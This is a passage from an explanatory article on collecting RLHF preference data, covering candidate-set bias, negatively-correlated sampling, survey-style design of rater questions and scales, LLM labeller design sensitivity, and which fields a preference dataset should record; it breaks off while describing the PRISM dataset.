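Even attentive raters from a representative sample can choose only among the replies they are shown. Polling shows how much the options offered can affect people's answers. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll that asked Americans after the 2008 presidential election which issue had mattered most to their vote. When an interviewer read out five issues, 58% chose the economy, but when respondents had to answer in their own words, only 35% named it. Only 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, though they were free to, compared with 43% of those who didn't hear it.

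The replies shown to raters can limit or tilt the preferences they express, just as the answer options can in a poll. This problem is called candidate-set bias. Pollsters write their own options, but developers usually leave a language model to write the replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gives the example of a hypothetical user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model hardly ever writes the religious reply, raters who want it will have to choose between two secular replies, perhaps by length or warmth.

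The Bradley–Terry formula cannot recover preferences about a kind of reply that raters never saw. If no candidate mentions faith, the recorded choices are equally consistent with a population that would love religious replies and one that would hate them. The reward model will still score a religious reply, but that score will not be based on any rater's judgment of religious replies.

### Why separate draws come out alike

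Developers typically draw each candidate response independently, with a setting called temperature that controls how randomly the model picks each word. Suppose a model expresses traditional values in 4% of its responses. The chance that a set of four responses includes at least one of these is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 responses, which is too many for a rater to compare.

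Zhang and colleagues found that raising a model's temperature does not reliably widen the range of values in its replies, since the model can express the same outlook in many different words.

Earlier training may partly explain the narrow range of a model's replies. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) attribute this narrowing to the KL penalty, which they argue makes models overweight majority opinions. Companies prefer to collect comparisons of their own model's replies, so a model narrowed by one round of training could produce the replies that raters compare in the next.

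Responses drawn from several companies' models may still be too similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. In 750 replies from 15 mostly newer models, they found one dominant metaphor, the river, and a long tail of rarer ones. They also object that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison and used a similarity threshold that many pairs of replies exceed even when their ideas differ.

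Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated. Among replies that settled on a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. If a developer drew four of those replies at random, all four would be about rivers roughly half the time (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). But rarer metaphors do appear, and in the same study, changing the prompt raised measured diversity without retraining.

### What people chose when the options differed

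Zhang and colleagues began with an exploratory study of about 200 people in each of five countries to find out whether people want values that models seldom express. Participants judged sets of replies and also wrote their preferred replies to four prompts. Pew Research Center describes a similar practice, in which researchers ask open questions in a pilot to discover which options a closed question should include.

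Two dimensions stood out, both of which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family ties and authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as individual autonomy and diversity.

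For the main study, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with each national sample representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and showed each person 20 of them at random. Participants chose among four replies to each prompt. One was the default reply of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Of the other three, two took opposite sides of a value dimension and one took a balanced position between them. To produce these three, the researchers had Llama generate replies with different perspectives, then selected and labelled three by hand.

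About 70% of the prompts concerned the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions. For these prompts, a secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average score of their choices, excluding any times they picked the default. In all five countries, the scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in every direction.

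The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply that people had seen and scored it 1, 0.5 or 0. In English, nearly all the models' average scores were on the secular-rational side of one scale and the self-expression side of the other. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

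Zhang and colleagues found that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preferences. They counted a person as matched if that person scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two dimensions. The other 59% of people scored below every model on at least one dimension, but this does not mean that they dislike the models' answers.

### How much the 41% can bear

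The 41% leaves out choices of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The share was 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues give a sound reason for the exclusion. The default usually leaned the same way as one of the selected replies, so counting it would give that side two of the four options. When they did count it, scores shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial group in every country still leaned towards survival values, and the split between traditional and secular-rational values remained balanced.

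The scores are also noisy because each rests on few choices. Participants saw an average of 14 prompts about the two dimensions, or seven on each if the prompts were evenly divided. After the default choices are removed, a typical American has fewer than three choices left per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the three labelled replies would average 0.5, but their score over three choices would have a standard deviation of 0.24. A group of such people would also produce scores that centre on "balanced" and spread widely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have chosen for reasons other than values, which could account for some of the spread they attribute to differing values.

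Each model's score on a dimension is an average over every prompt, so models' scores vary less by chance than people's scores do. This alone makes models look more alike than people, but it cannot explain why almost all the models lean the same way. Counting the kinds of replies in sets of four draws therefore gives stronger evidence against drawing responses independently. Averaged across the models, only 15% of these sets included a traditional reply and 30% included a survival reply.

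These counts depend on the automated judge, which agreed with the researchers' labels on 80–84% of comparisons for the traditional dimension and 88–91% for the survival dimension. If its mistakes were random, they would make the models look less one-sided than they are. For example, a model that gave secular replies 90% of the time would appear to give them 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) if the judge were right 80% of the time. A judge that too readily called replies secular would make the model look more one-sided. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the exact percentages describe an older generation.

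Two dimensions cannot cover everything people value. The researchers argue that two are enough to show that a dataset fails, because one that misses such broad divisions can hardly be trusted to capture finer ones. They concede that their positive result is weaker, since a method that works on these two dimensions may not work on others. On these prompts, the dimensions also explained differences within countries but not between them, so they may not be the main way people's tastes in chatbot replies vary.

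### Asking for the replies together

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively-correlated sampling, in which one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. Their version needs only a prompt:

1. The developer gives a single model the user's message with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", and tells it to mark where each response begins.
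2. The model writes all four in one output. When it starts the second reply the first is already part of its input, so it can write something different.
3. A program splits the output at the markers, and the rater sees four separate replies.

With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival reply rose from 30% to 53%, although neither value appears in the instruction.

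Negative correlation cannot account for all of this gain. If each reply still had a 4% chance of being traditional, at most 4 × 4% = 16% of sets would contain a traditional reply, even if no set contained two. If that chance varied between prompts in the most favourable way, the maximum would rise to about 22%. The equivalent maximum for survival values is about 44%. The instruction must therefore also have made both values more common overall. This fits the researchers' view that models have learned about these values but don't express them by default. It also means that raters judge some replies that the model would almost never give a user, which fits poorly with developers' preference for on-policy data.

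### Training on the new candidates

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better candidate replies lead to better learning by building three datasets from 5,463 opening prompts in PRISM. The first used independent draws from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the second used PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated replies from the same Llama model. A GPT-4o judge, instructed to favour one value at a time, picked the preferred reply in each set of candidates.

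They then tried four ways of teaching a model that preference. Prompt-steering shows the model ten preferred replies as examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate preferred replies. The other two start from the SFT model and apply either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several replies to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on 608 unseen prompts in which the judge favoured the adapted 70-billion-parameter Llama over the original, so 50% means no change.

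| Target value | Method | Independent draws, one model | Independent draws, 21 models | Negatively-correlated, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompt-steering | 50.5 | 51.6 | 58.5 |
| Traditional | SFT | 50.2 | 54.1 | 70.8 |
| Traditional | SFT + DPO | 49.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 |
| Traditional | SFT + GRPO | 61.6 | 58.9 | 79.4 |
| Survival | Prompt-steering | 43.3 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| Survival | SFT | 52.2 | 60.0 | 78.4 |
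| Survival | SFT + DPO | 58.1 | 60.0 | 85.2 |

One model prompted to give varied replies did better than 21 models sampled independently. This is probably because, when four replies express the same values, the judge finds them tied and picks one arbitrarily, which leaves the model little to learn from in training.

The gains were uneven. For self-expression values, DPO on the new candidates reached 87.1%, but for secular-rational values it reached only 64.0%, and the other three methods stayed below 57%. Zhang and colleagues claim an improvement for every method and value, but when the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model was prompt-steered towards survival values, it won 42.8% of contests with the new candidates, compared with 49.4% with PRISM's original ones.

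Some of the GRPO comparisons also involve different KL penalties, because the researchers used a stronger one where training would otherwise have collapsed. Models trained on PRISM's replies, for example, began answering "no" to almost everything. For the larger model and survival values, the win rate rose from 57.3% with independent draws from Llama to 88.4% with negatively correlated ones, but the penalty was eight times as strong for the independent draws, which may explain part of the gap. For traditional values, the penalty was the same in both one-model datasets, and the win rate still rose from 61.6% to 79.4%.

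The judge, rather than people, supplied the preferences in these experiments. It agreed with hand labels on 85.8% of 120 test comparisons for the traditional dimension and 78.3% for the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues respond to concerns about these errors by pointing out that the same judge labelled the data and marked the results, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's preference, even a slightly mistaken one. That is a good answer to concerns about the errors, but the judge considered only one value. Human raters also care about accuracy, tone and length, so a model would probably learn that value more slowly from their choices.

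### Stereotypes and unwanted replies

A model asked for diverse values might produce caricatures, such as a religious reply that no religious person would write. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which models flattened the views of the demographic groups they simulated. Their own evidence consists of examples. To the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent GPT-4o replies all began "Of course!" and asked much the same question. The negatively correlated set included a reply that offered to talk through the task and another that defended slowing down. Neither is a caricature, but Llama's set had a reply beginning "As someone who values productivity", which sounds more like a character than an assistant. When the researchers later collected human choices for their public Community Alignment dataset, they told the model not to use openings like this. A fairer test would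 be to ask people who hold a value whether the reply meant for them sounds right, especially on subjects like religion.

Because the default reply is popular, many raters may not want the new candidates. A reply that everyone rejects still gives the reward model some information, but it takes a place that a closer competitor could have filled. In the first round of each conversation in their dataset, the researchers showed three varied replies alongside the default, so raters could still choose it. They also say they do not recommend steering models towards all preferences, and see the ability to represent them as an intermediate step.

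Varied responses can also come from human writing. *CommunityBench* (2026) builds its option sets from Reddit comments that are relevant to the request but unlike each other, mixing popular with unpopular comments and positive with negative ones. Because real people hold these views, the options are less likely to reflect invented stereotypes. However, Reddit's users are self-selected, and their comments may not resemble a chatbot's replies.

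*TaP* (2025) collects replies from 65 models, sorts them into five clusters by similarity and keeps one from each. This reduces the number of possible comparisons per prompt from 2,080 to ten. But the procedure always produces five clusters, even if all 65 replies express the same values and differ only in style. It also cannot include a view that none of the models expressed.

The right kind of variety also depends on what the raters are judging. Pharmacists checking a dosage, for example, need responses that give different doses. Four responses that express different values but give the same wrong dose would not help them.

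## Writing the instructions, the question and the answer scale

After choosing the raters and the replies, a developer has to write the task. Survey researchers use the term "instrument" for everything a respondent sees and answers with: the instructions, question, answer options, order and layout. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) gives a classic example of how much the instrument matters. People answer differently when a survey asks whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television than when it asks whether the government should allow them.

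Most of the evidence on labelling comes from people judging tweets one at a time, so it applies only by analogy to comparisons of chatbot replies.

### Reading level, definitions and examples

Survey guidelines recommend a reading level no higher than eighth grade (about age 13), according to Eckman and colleagues. A developer can check this easily, but the check misses a lot. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, a common measure of reading level, uses only the length of sentences and words:

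grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Different adults would interpret "better" differently in the question "Which response is better?", even though a nine-year-old could read it. The question has four words and six syllables, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 3.7.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite research on preference data in which raters had wide discretion to interpret principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and interpreted them differently. They also cite experiments in which people changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Telling raters that their answers will train an AI can therefore change what they choose.

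Survey respondents rarely click on definitions, so Eckman and colleagues recommend putting them in the question itself. OpenAI's interface for InstructGPT put extra information about three of its questions behind links or pop-ups. Examples also help, but they can narrow the answers. When a survey question lists only common examples, respondents tend to leave out less common cases. Similarly, labellers lean too heavily on the examples in their guidelines, which can make a model look better than it is, presumably because the test labels are skewed in the same way as the training labels.

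A developer should define the quality being rated in the question, include some unusual examples, and ask a few people to explain the draft in their own words. Survey researchers call this last step cognitive interviewing. This advice comes from survey research and has little direct support from labelling experiments.

### One screen or several

A developer who wants two labels for each item can show both on one screen and ask raters to tick all that apply, or ask a separate yes/no question about each. In surveys, separate questions encourage people to consider every option, but some people tend to say "yes" whatever the question.

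Kern and colleagues tested this with 917 Americans recruited through Prolific in late 2022. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a task that involved labelling tweets as containing hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000, and three people labelled each tweet in each version. The researchers then trained a separate set of BERT models (small language models often used for classification) on the labels from each version and tested them on labels pooled from all five. The accuracy figures are the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, so guessing would score 50%.

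| Version of the task | Labelled hate speech (%) | Labelled offensive (%) | Model accuracy, hate speech (%) | Model accuracy, offensive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8 | 51.6 | 69.0 | 77.2 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6 | 58.8 | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2 | 58.5 | 68.1 | 80.2 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5 | 54.4 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
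| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8 | 59.0 | 69.6 | 79.4 |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. They could not tell why it lowered the rates. People may have ticked one box and stopped, or seeing the two categories together may have made them think more about how the categories differ. The hate speech button also came first, and the researchers regret not testing the reverse order.

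Eckman and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that separate screens collect better data. Kern and colleagues conclude more cautiously that no version is clearly best, and the results support them. For offensive language, the models trained on one-screen labels did worst, even when tested on one-screen labels. For hate speech, they did better than the models trained on one of the two-screen versions, and on another performance measure they narrowly came first. The researchers chose many tweets that earlier labellers had disagreed on, so the effects may be larger than in an ordinary collection.

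An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that effort matters as well as layout. In *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022) describe a study in which 1,007 people labelled 20 tweets. One version asked for a single category. Another asked about hate speech first, then about offensive language only if the answer was "no". The last asked about offensive language first, then about hate speech only if the answer was "yes". Kern and colleagues quote the published rates, and the share of tweets with neither label can be calculated by subtraction.

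| Version | Hate speech (%) | Offensive (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 41.3 | 40.0 | 18.7 |
| Hate speech first | 46.6 | 35.4 | 18.0 |
| Offensive language first | 39.3 | 33.8 | 26.9 |

Annotators labeled more tweets as hate speech when answering "yes" to hate speech saved them a click, and more tweets received no label when answering "no" to offensive language saved a click. Annotators avoiding extra work would produce this pattern, but the order of the questions could also explain it.

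A later experiment also found that people avoid extra work. In *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), people reviewed labels that they believed an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a suggestion if they had to supply the right value when reporting an error. People who were more sceptical of AI judged the suggestions more accurately.

When collecting preference data, it makes sense to ask about each quality separately and to make every answer take the same number of clicks. Kern and colleagues also suggest using more than one version of a task, so that no single layout affects all the data.

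### The order of the items

Earlier items can affect how people judge later ones. A rude tweet may seem mild after a vicious one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. In the 2022 experiment, people labelled the same middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time when they had first seen less hateful tweets, but 33% of the time when they had first seen more hateful ones. These figures come from preliminary slides, where they are presented as only "some evidence" of order effects.

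Tiredness and boredom could also change people's answers over time. Beck reports a follow-up study in which people became slightly less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on. The last two rows of Kern and colleagues' results fit this pattern. People applied the offensive language label 54.4% of the time when it came in the second pass through the tweets, compared with 59.0% when it came in the first. For hate speech, the figures were 31.8% and 33.5%.

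Comparisons should reduce some of these effects. If a run of terrible replies makes the next two look equally better than they are, the rating of each would rise, but the difference between them would stay the same. However, raters comparing two replies may favour one side of the screen. Suppose 60% choose reply A when it is on the left and 50% choose it when it is on the right. A developer that always puts A on the left will record 60%, whereas one that randomises the sides will record 55%.

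Developers should randomise both the side on which each response appears and the order of the prompts. Randomising does not remove order effects, but it stops one sequence from influencing every annotator in the same way. Eckman and colleagues note that randomising conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the item the model would learn most from next.

### Ties and "don't know"

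Survey researchers have argued for years about whether to offer a "don't know" option. It gives people an easy way to avoid thinking, but without it, people who have no opinion must invent one. In the 2022 tweet experiment, half the labellers had the option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change.

That result is reassuring about laziness, but it may not apply to harder questions. Most people feel able to say whether a tweet is hateful, but far fewer can judge a drug dosage. More recent survey work gives reasons to keep the "don't know" option. *Dismissing "Don't Know" Responses to Perceived Risk Survey Items* (2022) argues that people who answer "don't know" about health risks often do lack knowledge, and that omitting the option may threaten the validity of the research. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* reports a preregistered experiment in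 the United States in which offering "don't know" changed estimates of public opinion.

A rater who calls two replies equal has judged both. Ties are common in preference data. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) let people answer "equal" when comparing two chatbot replies, and they did so in 30.9% of 500 comparisons.

How the developer handles "no difference" answers affects the reward model. Suppose that, out of 100 raters, 40 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 see no difference. Bansal and colleagues dropped ties before training, which would exaggerate A's lead by giving it 40 of 60 votes and a reward difference of ln(40/20) = 0.69. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training formula counts a tie as half a vote for each side, which gives A 60 of 100 votes and a difference of ln(60/40) = 0.41.

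A forced choice would also give about 0.41 if the 40 undecided raters picked at random. But if they all chose the longer reply, and that was A, it would get 80 votes and the difference would be ln(80/20) = 1.39. The developer would infer a strong preference that most of these raters did not have. The developer should therefore offer "about equal" and "I can't judge" as separate answers, keep the "about equal" answers in the training data, and leave out the "can't judge" answers.

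### Comparing replies or rating them

Unlike a comparison, a rating can show that both replies are poor, but people may find it hard to score something like a poem in the style of Shakespeare.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether rating replies and comparing them in pairs lead to the same preferences. Alpaca-7B, an early open model, wrote five replies to each of a range of instructions. People rated single replies from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs. The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences, so that a reply with a 5 beat one with a 4. The two methods gave the same result in only 40.6% of the 500 human comparisons.

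Most of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons involved ties. In 27.5% of cases, the two replies had equal ratings but people comparing them picked a winner, and in 17.5% the ratings differed but the comparison was a tie. The two methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of cases, which is still about a third of the cases in which both produced a winner.

Much of the inconsistency between ratings and comparisons could come from ordinary disagreement between people rather than from the difference in format. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point whenever only one side said "equal". Scored in the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 40.6% + ½ × 45.0% = 63.1% of the time. The match is only rough, because the two figures may combine raters' answers differently.

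The format human judges used also affected which system seemed best. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca replies to each new instruction. Human judges evaluated the chosen replies against those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared replies directly, Alpaca on its own won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained system 39.2% and the comparison-trained system 45.1%. When the judges rated replies instead, the ratings-trained system's win rate was 5.0 percentage points above Alpaca's, and the comparison-trained system's was 4.3 points above.

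Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the system trained on the same format, but the evidence is thin for one of the two formats. With 553 test instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the gap of 0.7 points in that format is indistinguishable from a tie. The safer conclusion is that a lead of 5.9 points in one format nearly disappeared in the other. A developer can use comparisons to train a reward model, but should evaluate the finished model in both formats and ask separately whether the replies are acceptable.

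### Length, confidence and style

When a question asks only which reply is better, raters can reward qualities the developer didn't mean to measure. Lambert describes one such bias, towards verbose replies. Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length between preferred and rejected replies, whether people or GPT-3.5 judged them, but they had capped the replies at a short maximum length, which limited how much length could affect the judgments.

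A confident tone is a more serious problem because it can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo varied how assertive replies sounded and found that this skewed how many factual errors people thought they saw. They also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy. If these findings hold, adding a separate question about accuracy won't be enough, because a confident tone can affect that answer too. Raters also need time and permission to look things up.

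In one case from Bansal and colleagues, people comparing two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating the replies marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. A few cases like this can't show how often the two formats disagree, but they suggest that comparing and rating direct people's attention to different things.

### Visible and hidden numbers

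People may associate a scale from 1 to 7 with school marks or product reviews, so a 5 can mean "good" to one person and "disappointing" to another. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of ratings were above 4, and many were 7. When ratings cluster like this, replies can tie even when people see a difference between them. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether hiding the numbers would help. It seems reasonable to show people only verbal labels and have the software convert them to numbers, but developers should test this first.

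Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide better evidence about showing raters numbers that describe the options themselves. In their driving game, a vehicle moves across a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining points for useful things such as reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring, then compared short stretches of two routes. The researchers tested whether an algorithm that was not given the scoring could infer it from those choices.

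The algorithm has to assume what people compare. They might compare partial return, the points each route has collected so far, or regret, the points each route has lost relative to the best possible play. Suppose the destination is worth 50 points, a coin is worth 1, and each move loses 1. The vehicle starts five moves away, so the best possible total is 45. Route A goes two moves the wrong way and picks up a coin. It has collected −1 and can still gain 43, so its best total is 42 and its regret is 3. Route B goes two moves the right way. It has collected −2 and can still gain 47, so its regret is 0. On partial return, A leads by one point, and the logistic formula predicts that 73% of choices will favour it. On regret, B leads by three points, and the formula predicts 95% for B.

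In one study, 39 people saw each route's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. No one was told to use the numbers, but people's choices moved towards whichever quantity they saw. A chatbot developer could not display these numbers, because it does not know people's true reward function. But a score from another model or a count of other users' votes might influence raters in the same way, so the developer should hide them.

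### Better measurement or a better fit

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried training people, which a developer could do in practice. They taught one group of ten people to calculate partial return and another group of ten to calculate regret, and to choose accordingly. Both groups' choices moved towards the formula they had learned. When people learned the method in one game and applied it in another, the effect carried over for partial return but not for regret. People taught regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them.

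The simplest method was to change the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people in each group, only the wording about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift, and it was small. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to steer people towards one formula significantly steered them towards another. These tests also compare individual choices, many made by the same person, so they probably overstate how certain the results are.

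The researchers defend this approach by pointing out that every algorithm is based on some account of how people choose. If the account is wrong, the algorithm will interpret the choices incorrectly, and changing the question may be easier than finding a perfect account of human behaviour. They also say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves.

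That distinction holds in the game because the researchers set the scoring. It is harder to maintain for chatbot replies, where a rater may have no settled preference until the question prompts one. Training raters to give more consistent answers might then create the preference that the reward model learns.

Even in the game, a better fit did not guarantee a better result. People taught partial return made choices that fitted the formula more closely than the control group's, but the algorithm learned worse reward functions from them. When people were taught regret in one game and tested in another, their choices fitted no better, but the algorithm learned more from them. So a developer can't judge a new question by how well its formula fits the answers, and needs an outside check, such as whether the reward model predicts the choices of people who never had the training.

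Developers can legitimately steer raters in some ways. Under partial return, winning a lottery is better than losing it, while under regret, buying the ticket was a mistake. Both judgments are sound, and people know which one to give if the question is clear. Likewise, a developer can ask about accuracy instead of overall quality if it wants to know about accuracy. But if it chooses a wording only because the answers suit its algorithm, it is coaching its raters, which is a problem whenever it wants their own preferences.

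These findings apply only indirectly to most RLHF, because the competing formulas give mostly the same results when people judge single replies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to matter more for longer tasks.

### When a language model does the labelling

The instrument still matters when a language model does the labelling. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (September 2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues had seven models each label the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the model gave both labels together and in which order, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

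The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When a model repeated the same design, median kappa was 0.91. When the design changed, it fell to 0.76, and agreement with the majority of human labellers was 0.54. The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and design. A developer who ran a single design three times would have seen consistent labels and missed most of this variation.

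When models labelled tweets for offensiveness, showing six at once lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. Asking for confidence scores raised it by 2.3 points, so the request changed the labels that the scores were meant to assess. The scores were also a poor guide to human judgment, differing by 16 to 22 points from how often a model agreed with an individual person. They were within about 5 to 10 points of how often a model agreed with its own other labels.

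The share of tweets labelled hate speech varied 1.9 times as much across the models' designs as across the human ones, and the share labelled offensive varied 1.4 times as much. These ratios leave out the designs that asked for confidence, which no human version did, and are approximate because the remaining designs were not identical. Human results may not predict even the direction of an effect on models. Presenting both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points.

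Reiter and colleagues kept the wording of the definitions fixed, tested no Claude or Gemini models, and did not study comparisons between chatbot replies. They recommend trying at least two reasonable designs on the same items with the same model and reporting how much the answers change, which still seems sound advice for AI judges of preference data.

### Rewriting a poor question

Consider this question about the two replies on the South African president, with "Response A" and "Response B" as the only answers:

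> Which response demonstrates superior overall quality, considering helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy?

Suppose the developer wants to know which reply is more accurate and which style people like. It could use three screens instead:

> Which reply gets more of its facts right? Please look up anything you are unsure of. (Reply A / Reply B / About equal / I can't tell)
>
> Leaving the facts aside, which reply do you like better for its length and tone? (Reply A / Reply B / About equal / I can't tell)
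>
> Which of these replies would you be happy to get? (Only A / Only B / Both / Neither)

The original question scores above grade 22 on the Flesch–Kincaid formula, while "Which reply gets more of its facts right?" scores about grade 1. More importantly, raters no longer have to decide how to combine three qualities. A rater could judge that GPT-4's reply names the right president and still prefer the two-word style of "Jacob Zuma". The original question would have hidden this conflict by recording only one choice. The new version leaves out harmlessness because it seldom matters when someone asks for a president's name. For prompts where it does matter, the developer can add a question that defines the harm.

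Telling raters to look things up lets them check claims instead of relying on a confident tone. The second question says "you" because it asks for the rater's own taste, not a guess about other users or company policy. Raters who see no difference can say so without saying they don't know. The last question identifies cases where both replies are unacceptable. Every answer leads to the same number of screens, so raters can't save work by choosing a particular answer. The scale has no numbers. The software randomly chooses which reply goes on the left and keeps it there for all three screens.

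Asking about facts and style separately still leaves some problems. A rater who has just found a factual error may judge the tone more harshly, so half the raters should see the style question first. The developer must also decide how to combine the answers, which each rater did privately when there was only one overall question. It could, for example, use style only when two replies are about equally accurate. Separate questions also take longer to answer, so the same money buys fewer comparisons. To find out whether they are worth the cost, the developer could randomly give half its raters each version, train a reward model on each set of answers, and have experts check the facts in the new replies that each model scores highest.

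## Recording who answered and why

Many preference datasets keep only the prompt, the preferred reply and a rejected one. Anthropic's early public dataset, for example, does not show which rater made each choice. Zhang and colleagues counted only 115 raters in it, 28 of whom supplied most of the comparisons.

### What a bare choice leaves out

Without rater identifiers, an analyst can't work out how precise an estimate is. Suppose 20 people each compare 50 pairs of replies, and they choose the more cautious reply half the time. If all 1,000 choices were independent, the standard error would be √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. But one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by the design effect:

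design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same person. If 20 people make 50 choices each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 1,000 choices then carry about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. Estimating ρ requires knowing which choices came from the same person.

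The other replies on the screen are also worth recording. Suppose a rater scores four replies 82, 79, 40 and 12 out of 100. A file with only the winner and one loser contains one comparison, while the four scores give six. The scores also show that the rater thought the second reply was almost as good as the first, which would be lost if it were simply labeled "rejected" like the reply that scored 12.

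Recording how strongly raters prefer one reply over the other helps show whether the 64% result from earlier reflects a divided public or an indifferent one. Raters on both sides would report large differences between the replies if the public were divided, and small ones if it were indifferent.

A usable record would contain these fields for every answer:

| Field | What to store | What researchers can do with it |
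|---|---|---|
| Rater identifier | A random code that stays the same across sessions | Count people as well as choices, and link one person's answers |
| Background | Age band, region, language and other relevant traits | Compare groups and adjust their shares |
| Prompt | The full text, and who wrote it | Separate differences in taste from differences in topic |
| Candidates | Every reply on the screen, with its model and settings | See what the winner beat |
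| Order | The position of each reply | Measure position bias |
| Answer | The choice, including "about equal" and "I can't judge" | Keep ties apart from missing opinions |
| Strength | A rating, or the size of the preference | Tell near-ties from clear wins |
| Reason | The rater's own words | Learn which quality the rater says decided the choice |
| Time | Seconds spent on the answer | Look for rushed work |
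| Instrument version | The exact instructions, question and layout | Check whether a change in wording changed the answers |

Software can record the order, time and version with almost no extra work. Raters have to spend time giving their background, strength of preference and reasons, so a developer has to decide how much of each to ask for.

### How PRISM collected its data

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of the South African example, covers much of this list. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. They sought 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies with quotas, because otherwise Europeans and North Americans would have filled most of the places. The two census-matched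 samples still came out somewhat skewed, which the researchers partly corrected afterwards.

Participants began with a survey that asked how familiar they were with language models and recorded their age, education, religion and other details. They also described their values and wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. Finally, they used sliders to rate how important it was for a model to be factual, creative, safe and so on.

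The researchers then asked each person to hold six conversations. Two could be about anything, two had to concern something that reflected the person's values, and two had to concern something controversial in their community or country. For each conversation:

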